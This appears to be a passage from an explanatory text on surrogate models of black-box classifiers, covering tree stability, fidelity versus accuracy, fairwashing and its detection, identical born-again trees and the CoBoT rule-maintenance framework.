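Step 3 works because the lead of one question over another behaves like an average over the inputs, so its random error shrinks as the sample grows. The fresh sample has a random error of its own, which doubles the variance. For a lead of $\Delta$ after $n$ queries, the chance of a reversal is roughly

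$$p = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ measures how much individual inputs vary in their effect on the lead. Halving the lead therefore quadruples the number of queries. If 1,000 queries leave a 30% chance of a reversal, about 6,000 bring it down to 10%. For an exact tie, like the one between savings and a guarantor in the loan tree, no number is enough, which is why the method needs a maximum.

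Zhou and colleagues set the maximum at 500,000 queries per question and rebuilt the tree for the same random forest 100 times. They compared this with trees grown from a single batch of queries, nine times the size of the training data. Trees counted as different if any feature or threshold differed. These are five of their eight datasets:

| Dataset | Different trees in 100, single batch | Different trees in 100, with the test | Share of the commonest tree, with the test |
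|---|---|---|---|
| Depression questionnaire | 100 | 6 | 86% |
| Climate simulations | 100 | 4 | 86% |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 6 | 69% |
| White wine | 100 | 25 | 30% |
| Cars | 70 | 41 | 13% |

The two kinds of tree agreed with the forest about equally often, on roughly 80% of inputs or more. A reader could not tell from the fidelity score alone whether a tree would recur in 86 of 100 repetitions or in none.

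The trees had up to 31 questions, so making one this stable could take 15.5 million queries. That may be acceptable for someone with the model on their own computer, but hardly for a customer of a paid service. A tree can be unreliable even when each of its questions is reliable. If each of 31 questions had an independent 95% chance of recurring, the whole tree would recur only 20% of the time. With seven questions, it would recur 70% of the time, so a builder who can make only a limited number of queries should stabilise the top of the tree and warn readers that the rest may change.

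### Comparing whole trees

In *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022) apply the same reasoning to complete trees. They grow 100 candidate trees from different synthetic samples and group those that split on the same features at the same positions. They then estimate how many queries a fresh sample would need to lead to the same choice of group.

On the breast cancer data, with seven questions per tree and 1,000 queries, the most common tree accounted for only 11% of 100 rebuilds. Its first question was about the radius, while the first question in one of the runners-up was about the perimeter. When the method could use up to 100,000 queries, the most common tree's share rose to 94%. On a set of mammography records, it rose from 44% to 100%. But for breast cancer trees with seven levels of questions, the method seemed to add no stability, because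 too many candidates performed almost equally well.

These percentages depend heavily on the settings. The 2018 method's most common breast cancer tree appeared in 69% of rebuilds in the original test, but in only 14% when Zhou and colleagues ran the method for comparison in 2022, with smaller trees and different synthetic data.

It is also easy to read too much into a share of 94%. More queries measure small differences in fidelity more precisely, which makes the choice of tree repeatable. If the tree that starts with the radius is slightly more faithful than the tree that starts with the perimeter, it will win nearly every time, even though the two are almost equally faithful. A high share means that another builder would get the same tree, but other trees may explain the forest as well. A builder should therefore show the closest rivals next to the winner, with their fidelity.

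Unrealistic inputs can also make trees look more stable. In one test, Zhou and colleagues drew each feature independently, and the small trees became more repeatable. They note that the differences between the candidates may lie in combinations of features that rarely occur in practice.

Both methods hold the black box fixed, so neither shows whether the tree would change if the black box were retrained. Zhou and colleagues partly addressed this for random forests in 2018. Before splitting a node, they test whether the forest's predictions there vary more than the randomness of its training data would explain. On 500 simulated datasets in which a single split captured the whole pattern, the test allowed that split in 497 and never allowed a further one.

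### Stable because it cannot adapt

A shadow that rejects every applicant is perfectly stable but explains nothing about the classifier. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos describe a milder form of this problem in local shadows. Most LIME variants fit a weighted sum, and their near-perfect stability is "often a byproduct of the surrogate's inflexibility".

Their own results on eight datasets support this. The stability of the weighted sums never fell below 0.980, where 1 is perfect, but their fidelity ranged from 0.243 to 0.886. On California house prices, the weighted sum had a stability of 0.999 and a fidelity of 0.297. It gave nearly the same explanation every time, and that explanation missed most of what the black box did. Stability is worth reporting only alongside fidelity, and it is most useful for choosing between shadow models that are about equally faithful.

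### Matching importance rankings

Patir and colleagues support their diabetes shadow model by comparing its feature importance with the network's. The four features with the largest effect when shuffled were the same in both models. Two random choices of four features from eight would match only once in 70 times, so the match is unlikely to be luck.

Glucose helps to predict diabetes in the patients' records, so almost any accurate model will rely on it, including one that has nothing to do with the network. The shadow's feature ranking should therefore be compared with that of a tree trained on the recorded diagnoses, rather than with chance. If that tree's ranking also matched the network's, the shadow's match would be no evidence that it had copied anything particular to the network. Patir and colleagues do not give a ranking for such a tree.

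A feature ranking also leaves out the direction of each effect. Consider a shadow that approves loan applicants with an income unless they have both savings and a guarantor. Changing income changes the shadow's answer on 12 of the 16 inputs, changing savings or the guarantor changes it on four each, and changing the phone contract changes it on none. The counts for the lender's classifier are the same. Yet the shadow rejects applicants for having both savings and a guarantor, and it agrees with the classifier on only 12 inputs.

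Anyone with a set of records can measure a feature's importance directly on the black box by shuffling that feature's values and querying the model. A shadow model adds something when it shows how the features combine, so its builder needs to check this part, for example by changing the savings input in both models and seeing whether approvals change in the same way.

### Copying a model but not its advantage

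Eshbaugh trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted one linear model to the network's predictions and another to the actual costs. The scores are $R^2$, the share of variation explained.

| Model | Agreement with the network | Agreement with actual costs |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | – | 0.87 |
| Linear model fitted to the network | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Linear model fitted to actual costs | – | 0.78 |

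The shadow looks faithful at 0.92, but it predicts costs worse than a linear model that ignores the network.

The direction of this result was to be expected. Least squares finds the linear formula with the smallest average squared error on the data used for fitting. The shadow is also a linear formula, so on those data the model fitted to actual costs must do at least as well as the shadow, whatever the network has learned. This is not guaranteed on new data, but it is likely when there are many records and few features.

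The size of the gap is more informative. Write $y$ for the actual costs, $h$ for the linear model fitted to them and $g$ for the shadow. If both fits use the same records, then on those records

$$\overline{(y-g)^2}-\overline{(y-h)^2}=\overline{(h-g)^2}$$

where the bars are averages. Dividing by the variance of the costs turns the left side into the difference in $R^2$, here 0.11. The two linear models' predictions would then typically differ by $\sqrt{0.11}$, or a third of a standard deviation of costs. The difference $h-g$ is also exactly what someone would get by fitting a linear model to the network's errors. A gap therefore means that the network is wrong in a systematic way that a linear correction could reduce. If its errors had no linear pattern, the two linear models would be identical.

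This makes 0.11 look suspiciously large. The network leaves only 0.13 of the variation unexplained, so a linear correction would raise its score from 0.87 to 0.98. Such an easy improvement seldom remains after a network has been trained well. The scores may come from records that neither fit used, and the equation holds only approximately for those. The experiment is good evidence that a faithful shadow can predict poorly, but weaker evidence of how much accuracy shadows usually lose.

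Even without that gap, an $R^2$ of 0.92 would be weak evidence that the shadow captures why the network predicts well. The shadow fails to account for 8% of the variation in the network's predictions, and that 8% could include most of what lets the network outperform the direct linear model by nine percentage points.

Eshbaugh's California housing test also compared the predictions of the network and its linear shadow with real prices, both inside and outside the middle 80% of incomes they were trained on.

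| Income group | Shadow's $R^2$ with the network | Network's error on real prices | Shadow's error on real prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest tenth | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest tenth | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Fidelity is nearly the same in the middle group and the highest tenth, but the network predicts better in one and the shadow in the other. This reversal is not certain, because the shadow's lead of 0.086 is only slightly larger than the reported uncertainty of 0.069 in the network's error. In the lowest tenth, fidelity falls sharply, but the shadow's predictions are slightly closer to real prices than in the middle group. Deciding which model to trust on new people therefore requires true outcomes, whether fidelity stays steady or falls.

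When the actual outcomes are known, a builder should also fit the same kind of readable model directly to them and report its accuracy next to the shadow's. If this second model is nearly as accurate as the black box, the owner may not need the black box, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for high-stakes decisions. Readers should not expect the shadow to show why the black box is more accurate if the second model falls far short of it.

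### Disagreements that fall on one group

Suppose 900 people from a majority group and 100 from a minority group apply for loans. The lender's classifier approves 450 of the majority (50%) and 20 of the minority (20%). A shadow model matches the classifier on every majority applicant but approves 50 of the minority, the classifier's 20 and 30 more. It agrees with the classifier on 970 of the 1,000 applicants, so its fidelity is 97%, yet it approves both groups at the same rate and doesn't reproduce the classifier's gap of 30 percentage points.

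In general, hiding a gap of size $\delta$ against a group that makes up a share $q$ of the population reduces fidelity by at most $q\delta$, here 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. This limit is lower for smaller groups, so an overall score is less useful for detecting gaps that affect them.

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, warn that a company could deliberately publish a shadow that makes an unfair model look fair. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. For each of two random forests, they searched for short lists of if-then rules that were at most half as unfair as the forest, and kept the most faithful.

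| Dataset | Groups | Forest's unfairness | Rule list's unfairness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census data | Women and men | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Criminal reoffending in Florida | Black and white defendants | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

Ranking the features by importance would also have reassured an auditor. In the census data, gender fell from second in the forest to last in the rule list, and in the reoffending data, race fell from fifth to thirteenth.

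The reoffending shadow should convince nobody, since it gets one answer in four wrong. The census result is more worrying because an auditor who expects a short rule list to be imperfect would see nothing unusual. About a third of the people in those data are women, so cutting the gap by 0.072 requires changing only about 2.4% of the answers. The rule list disagreed with the forest on 9.2%, so most of its disagreement probably came from its simplicity.

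A larger study, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), covered four datasets, four kinds of black box and four measures of unfairness. The fidelity figures below are for weighted-sum shadows that are at most half as unfair as the black box, and they hold for every black box and measure.

| Dataset | People | Groups | Black boxes' gap in favourable predictions | Fidelity |
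|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census data | 48,842 | Women and men | 0.16 to 0.17 | above 92% |
| Bank marketing | 41,175 | Aged 30 to 60 and others | 0.09 to 0.10 | above 96% |
| Criminal reoffending | 6,150 | Black and white defendants | 0.24 to 0.28 | above 81% |
| Credit card defaults | 29,986 | Women and men | 0.02 to 0.03 | above 90% |

The credit card and bank rows are weaker evidence than the census and reoffending rows that a shadow can hide a substantial gap. The credit card gap was so small that halving it moves one group's rate by little more than a percentage point. In the bank data, only about one customer in nine accepted the offer, so a shadow that always predicts "no" would probably agree with the black box most of the time, even though it has no gap.

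Testing on new people did not expose these shadows. Aïvodji and colleagues fitted them to one group and found that the shadows' fidelity and unfairness were similar in another. Comparing a shadow with other black boxes did not reliably expose it either. On the census data, one shadow built for a neural network matched that network on 95% of people and three other kinds of model on 93% to 95%.

For this reason, they propose looking at the range of unfairness among all shadows that reach a given fidelity. If the range for a very unfair model includes very fair shadows, a fair-looking shadow is no evidence of a fair model. If every faithful shadow is about as unfair as the black box, none can make it look much fairer than it is. They found a wider range for the census data than for the reoffending data. In the loan example, a shadow that can give any pattern of answers could have 97% fidelity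 and show any gap from zero to 51 points, when the true gap is 30. A small tree or a weighted sum can produce fewer patterns, so the range should be computed for the kind of shadow being used.

The range measures how much deception is possible, not whether any occurred. Aïvodji and colleagues suggest that low fidelity in particular subgroups might reveal a manipulated shadow, but they did not test this. It would work in the loan example, where fidelity is 100% for the majority and 70% for the minority, and in every disagreement the shadow approves someone the classifier would refuse. But low fidelity in a subgroup would not prove intent, because an honest mistake can have the same effect. The loan tree that lost its guarantor rule wrongly rejects people who rely on a guarantor, and if most of them are young, its fidelity will be lower for young applicants.

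An auditor who can query the black box can answer the fairness question more simply, without a shadow model, by running real applicants through the black box and comparing approval rates by group.

### When test queries get different answers

Every check so far assumes that the black box treats a tester's queries the same way it treats real applicants, which may be false. The owner controls the interface that testers use, and the model behind it could be an old version or one chosen to look better. Synthetic applicants may also differ enough from real ones to be treated differently. A shadow trained and tested on such answers could reach 100% fidelity without showing how the owner decides real loan applications.

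Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) argue in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that further queries to the same interface, however many, cannot rule out that its answers differ from the real decisions. The tester needs an independent record of real decisions, such as letters that applicants received and passed on, to compare with the interface's answers for the same people.

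The independent record need not be perfect. Some mismatches between it and the interface's answers will have innocent causes, such as a missing detail in an applicant's file, so the tester has to estimate how many an honest lender would produce and check whether the actual number is clearly higher. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues stress that this estimate must not come from the owner either, because an owner could inflate it to make real discrepancies look normal. A builder without an independent record should state that the fidelity score applies only to the answers the interface gave.

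## Shadows that must match every recorded answer

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to explaining a black box with a second model. If a shadow agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten. Someone reading its explanation of their own case cannot tell whether that case is one of the wrong ones, so they have no good reason to trust the explanation. If the shadow agrees every time, the lender could use it in place of the black box.

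An applicant who has the lender's decision can check whether the shadow gives the same answer, but the shadow can give the right answer for the wrong reason. For example, the loan tree that lost its guarantor rule correctly rejects an applicant who has only an income, but it implies that savings are the only remedy, when a guarantor would also do.

Rudin describes how the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on it too, even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin answers that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

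Some researchers require more than a high agreement rate. The strictest requirement is that the shadow match the black box on every possible input. A weaker one is that it match every answer recorded so far and be repaired whenever a new answer contradicts it.

### A single tree identical to a forest

Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, turn a random forest into the smallest single tree that gives the same answer on every input. They borrow the name from Breiman and Shang's born-again trees, but they draw no samples. They list every threshold that the forest's trees use. These thresholds cut the input space into cells, and the forest's answer is constant within each cell. The algorithm then finds the shallowest tree for a box of cells $R$ from the shallowest trees for its parts:

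$$\Phi(R)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if all cells in } R \text{ have the same answer}\\[2pt] 1+\min\limits_{\text{splits of } R}\ \max\{\Phi(R_1),\Phi(R_2)\} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\Phi$ is the number of levels of questions, and each split divides $R$ into $R_1$ and $R_2$ at one threshold. The algorithm stores the result for each box, because the same box comes up many times.

Suppose the lender's classifier is a forest of five tiny trees that vote. Two approve anyone with an income, one approves anyone with savings, one approves anyone with a guarantor, and one rejects everybody. An applicant gets three votes only with an income and at least one of savings or a guarantor, so the forest follows the lender's rule. Its three thresholds create eight cells. The shallowest single tree that gives the same answers has three levels, whether it starts with income or with savings. It needs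 four leaves if it starts with income and five if it starts with savings, so a search for the fewest leaves starts with income.

A tree whose answers always match the forest's cannot leave out the guarantor rule or replace income with the phone contract, because either change would give a wrong answer for some possible applicant. The matching tree with the fewest leaves includes a feature if and only if changing that feature can change the forest's answer, so it would show whether the forest uses race.

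### Why equality is hard to check

Vidal and colleagues prove that finding the smallest identical tree is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every forest. Even checking whether a finished tree is identical to the forest is NP-hard. Their proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C" can all be true at once. For $k$ conditions, they build a forest with one small tree per condition, which answers "true" when its condition holds, and $k-1$ trees that always answer "false". "True" wins the vote only if all $k$ conditions hold. A fast way to check whether this forest is identical to a tree that always answers "false" would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

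Testing random inputs can miss differences between the two models, because they might differ in very few cells. Eight features with five thresholds each already give $6^8$, or about 1.7 million, cells. Vidal and Ferry point out that comparing two single trees is much easier, because it only requires going through their leaves.

Finding an identical tree is still manageable for many small forests. For forests of ten trees with at most eight leaves each, finding the shallowest one took 7 seconds on average, and finding the one with the fewest leaves took about four minutes. A faster version samples 1,000 cells from each box and calls an exact solver only if all their answers agree. The solver then proves that the whole box has one answer or finds an exception. This version took 0.3 seconds on average and still guaranteed that the tree matched the forest, but the trees had about 20% more leaves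 than the minimum.

### How large the identical trees become

Vidal and colleagues built identical trees for forests trained on six datasets. The table gives the average number of leaves.

| Dataset | Records | Forest | Identical tree, fewest leaves | Identical tree, least depth | Least-depth tree after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 683 | 61 | 890 | 2,279 | 36 |
| Reoffending | 6,907 | 47 | 37 | 120 | 31 |
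| Credit risk | 10,459 | 47 | 39 | 71 | 16 |
| Pulsars | 17,898 | 43 | 12 | 20 | 13 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 54 | 170 | 460 | 79 |
| Wheat seeds | 210 | 56 | 215 | 451 | 22 |

On three datasets, the identical tree with the fewest leaves is smaller than the forest. On breast cancer, it has more leaves than the dataset has records, so many of its leaves cover combinations of measurements that appear in no record. A tree of this size can still explain a single decision. The shallowest identical trees for breast cancer averaged 12.5 levels, so a doctor could follow a patient's path in about a dozen questions.

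The growth can be far worse. In *On Computing Optimal Tree Ensembles*, Komusiewicz, Kunz and colleagues (2023) construct an example that can have nine features, each a whole number from 1 to 8. Each of nine trees uses seven questions to test whether a different number is even. The forest's majority vote then gives the answer to a simple question, whether most of the nine numbers are even. By their theorem, a single tree that matches this forest must contain more than 58,000 questions, although the forest has only 63.

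The last column gives the results after Vidal and colleagues remove every question that has no training record on one side. The pruned trees average 33 leaves and are 80.3% accurate on new records, compared with 80.4% for the forests. Each pruned tree still matches its forest on every training record but may differ from it elsewhere. On breast cancer, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 94.6%, so the pruned trees and the forests must disagree on at least 0.7% of new records.

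### Access to the model and partial equality

The method needs the forest's thresholds, which an outsider doesn't have. An outsider who can query every possible input, as in the loan example, can still build an identical tree. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* shows that an outsider can copy a tree or forest exactly if the service returns the nearest input with a different answer. Vidal and colleagues consider exact equality typically unattainable for neural networks.

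Someone with the model can also shrink it while keeping it a forest. In *Free Lunch in the Forest*, Emine, Forel and colleagues (2024) choose a few trees and new voting weights that reproduce the original answers on a finite set of inputs. A solver then searches the whole input space for an input where the two forests disagree. If it finds one, they add it to the set and choose again, repeating until no disagreement is left. On the reoffending data this reduced 50 voting trees to 13 without changing any answer, though a vote among 13 trees is still hard to read as a set of rules.

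Later methods require equality only on part of the input space. *PINE* (2026) guarantees equality for inputs whose plausibility score passes a threshold that the builder sets using real data. *PACE* (2026) also uses plausibility, and Vidal and Ferry explain that it further restricts the guarantee to inputs that the original model classifies confidently. These limits allow smaller models but also allow the earlier errors to recur. If everyone with an income has a phone contract, a guarantee for plausible applicants permits the tree that uses the phone contract. A guarantee for answers with at least 0.7 confidence permits the tree that omits the guarantor.

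### A "scientific theory" of a black box

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, ask for perfect agreement with recorded answers only. Their worry is that people explain the same model again and again with different methods, and that the results are soon lost or contradict one another. They propose one lasting record for each model, with three obligations:

- The shadow agrees with the black box on every recorded input, with no tolerated error rate.
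- If a new answer contradicts the shadow, its maintainers repair it by a procedure they have set out in advance.
- Documentation of the assumptions, design choices and updates allows a third party to check the work.

Separate procedures use this record to produce individual explanations. One might return the rule that covers a particular applicant, and another might return the nearest rule with a different outcome. The framework assumes that the black box stays fixed, so a retrained model needs a new record.

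The idea comes from constructive empiricism, Bas van Fraassen's philosophy of science, which requires a theory to fit what people can observe but not to be true about what they cannot. Müller and colleagues' version is weaker. Their summary of the philosophy refers to all *observable* phenomena, which include every answer the black box would give to a query. Read strictly, this would require a shadow to match the black box on every input, but they require agreement only with the observations available so far.

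### How CoBoT builds and repairs its rules

Müller and colleagues demonstrate the framework with an algorithm called CoBoT, short for Constructive Box Theoriser. Its rules are boxes. Each box sets a lower and an upper limit on a few features and assigns a class to the inputs inside. CoBoT handles one input at a time:

1. Query the black box for the input's class.
2. Use LIME, the local method described earlier, to score how strongly each feature supports that class. This takes 5,000 altered versions of the input.
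3. Choose up to three features with the highest positive scores, and save the input, its class and these features.
4. Look through the boxes that use exactly these features. If one contains the input and has the right class, tracing succeeds and nothing changes.
5. If no box contains the input, put it in a new box of its own.
6. If a box with the wrong class contains it, break that box up and give every saved input in it a box of its own.
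7. After step 5 or 6, join the closest boxes of the same class, but undo any join that overlaps another box.

If two saved inputs have identical values for the chosen features but different classes, no box can separate them. CoBoT then raises the limit from three features to four and rebuilds everything from the saved inputs.

The demonstration used a small neural network that sorts abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three classes from seven measurements. Its validation accuracy was 64%. CoBoT processed 4,177 observations, of which 187 (4.5%) triggered an update. The finished shadow had 20 boxes spread over 16 sets of features and agreed with every recorded answer. Two of the boxes contained a single observation, and CoBoT never had to raise its limit of three features.

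Perfect agreement alone is a weak achievement, because a list of all 4,177 inputs and their answers would also agree perfectly. Fitting them into 20 boxes is more impressive, but CoBoT uses the answers it is supposed to reproduce. LIME scores the features by their support for the class that the black box has already given, so the choice of features can reveal the class. With 20 boxes in 16 feature sets, at least 12 sets have only one box and therefore only one class. Müller and colleagues also remark that many feature sets seem to contain a single class. The boxes alone cannot be used to predict an answer, because finding out which features apply requires querying the black box.

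The record also omits most of the black box's answers, because running LIME on 4,177 inputs takes about 21 million queries and CoBoT saves only one answer per input. CoBoT's boxes could contradict many of the omitted answers and still agree perfectly with the record.

### Recorded answers and new inputs

Müller and colleagues explicitly do not require the shadow to be right about unseen inputs. Their demonstration used every available record, leaving none for a separate test, so its perfect agreement is weak evidence of how the shadow would perform on new inputs.

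The update history is more useful evidence because each observation tests CoBoT before CoBoT has adapted to it. If observations arrive in random order from the population of interest, the failure rate among the latest 1,000 is an estimate of how likely the next one is to fail. The overall failure rate of 4.5% includes the early observations, when CoBoT had hardly any boxes, so the later rate was probably lower. However, these rates measure how often tracing fails, and tracing uses the black box's answer.

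The loan example shows that a repair may not improve fidelity. The tree grown from the 12 filtered inputs approves applicants with an income and savings, and it matches all 12 recorded answers. Then the lender approves an applicant with an income and a guarantor but no savings. If the maintainer adds a question only where the tree failed, the tree checks for a guarantor when an applicant has an income but no savings, and it matches the lender's whole rule. If the maintainer instead regrows the tree from all 13 inputs, the new tree approves applicants with an income and a guarantor and ignores savings, because having a guarantor perfectly separates approved from rejected applicants among those with an income in the record. The new tree matches all 13 recorded answers, but its fidelity on the 16 possible inputs is still 87.5%, because it wrongly rejects applicants with an income and savings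 but no guarantor. The documented history would at least show that the advice to applicants had been reversed.

Repairs can also make the rules harder to read. Suppose one box approves applicants with an income of 30,000 to 50,000 and savings of 5,000 to 9,000, based on two people at opposite corners. The lender then rejects someone with an income of 40,000 and savings of 6,000. CoBoT replaces the box with three rules, each covering one person, because a box joining the two approved applicants would also contain the rejected one. A rejected applicant who asks why would learn only that the lender rejects people with exactly their income and savings.

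This rarely happened on the abalone data, but a black box with an irregular boundary could cause it often. Müller and colleagues put agreement ahead of readability, so their method doesn't limit the number of boxes. A builder who needs a short explanation could instead keep a small tree and publish the recorded exceptions with it.

### When each standard is worth its cost

Requiring a tree to match the forest on every input suits an owner whose forest has few features and who needs certainty about rare or unusual cases. The owner should build the matching tree and see how large it is. If it has 12 leaves, as on the pulsar data, it can replace the forest, which is what Rudin would want. A tree with 890 leaves can still explain individual decisions and show which features matter, but few people could read all of it.

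Requiring a shadow to match every recorded answer suits an organisation that keeps the same model for years and has to answer complaints about past decisions. The organisation can check that each explanation matches the decision it made, and an auditor can see how the rules changed. An outsider with a limited number of queries would usually do better to use them to grow an ordinary tree and measure its fidelity on fresh inputs.

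Neither standard justifies choosing a black box over a readable model that predicts equally well. Rudin argues that such models often exist for tabular data with meaningful features, and gives an example with three rules. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, their error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

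Vidal and Ferry are less optimistic about single trees and say they are rarely competitive on complex prediction tasks. The results for pruned trees partly support both views. Vidal and colleagues chose datasets on which forests clearly beat ordinary CART trees, yet single pruned trees, with 33 leaves on average, predicted almost as well as the forests. They needed the forests to find those trees, although an exact tree solver might have found equally good ones directly from the data.

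Rudin suggests banning black boxes for some high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Either rule would make a lender try an interpretable model before deploying a black box. Applicants and auditors don't choose the lender's model, and may still need a shadow to understand the one already in use.
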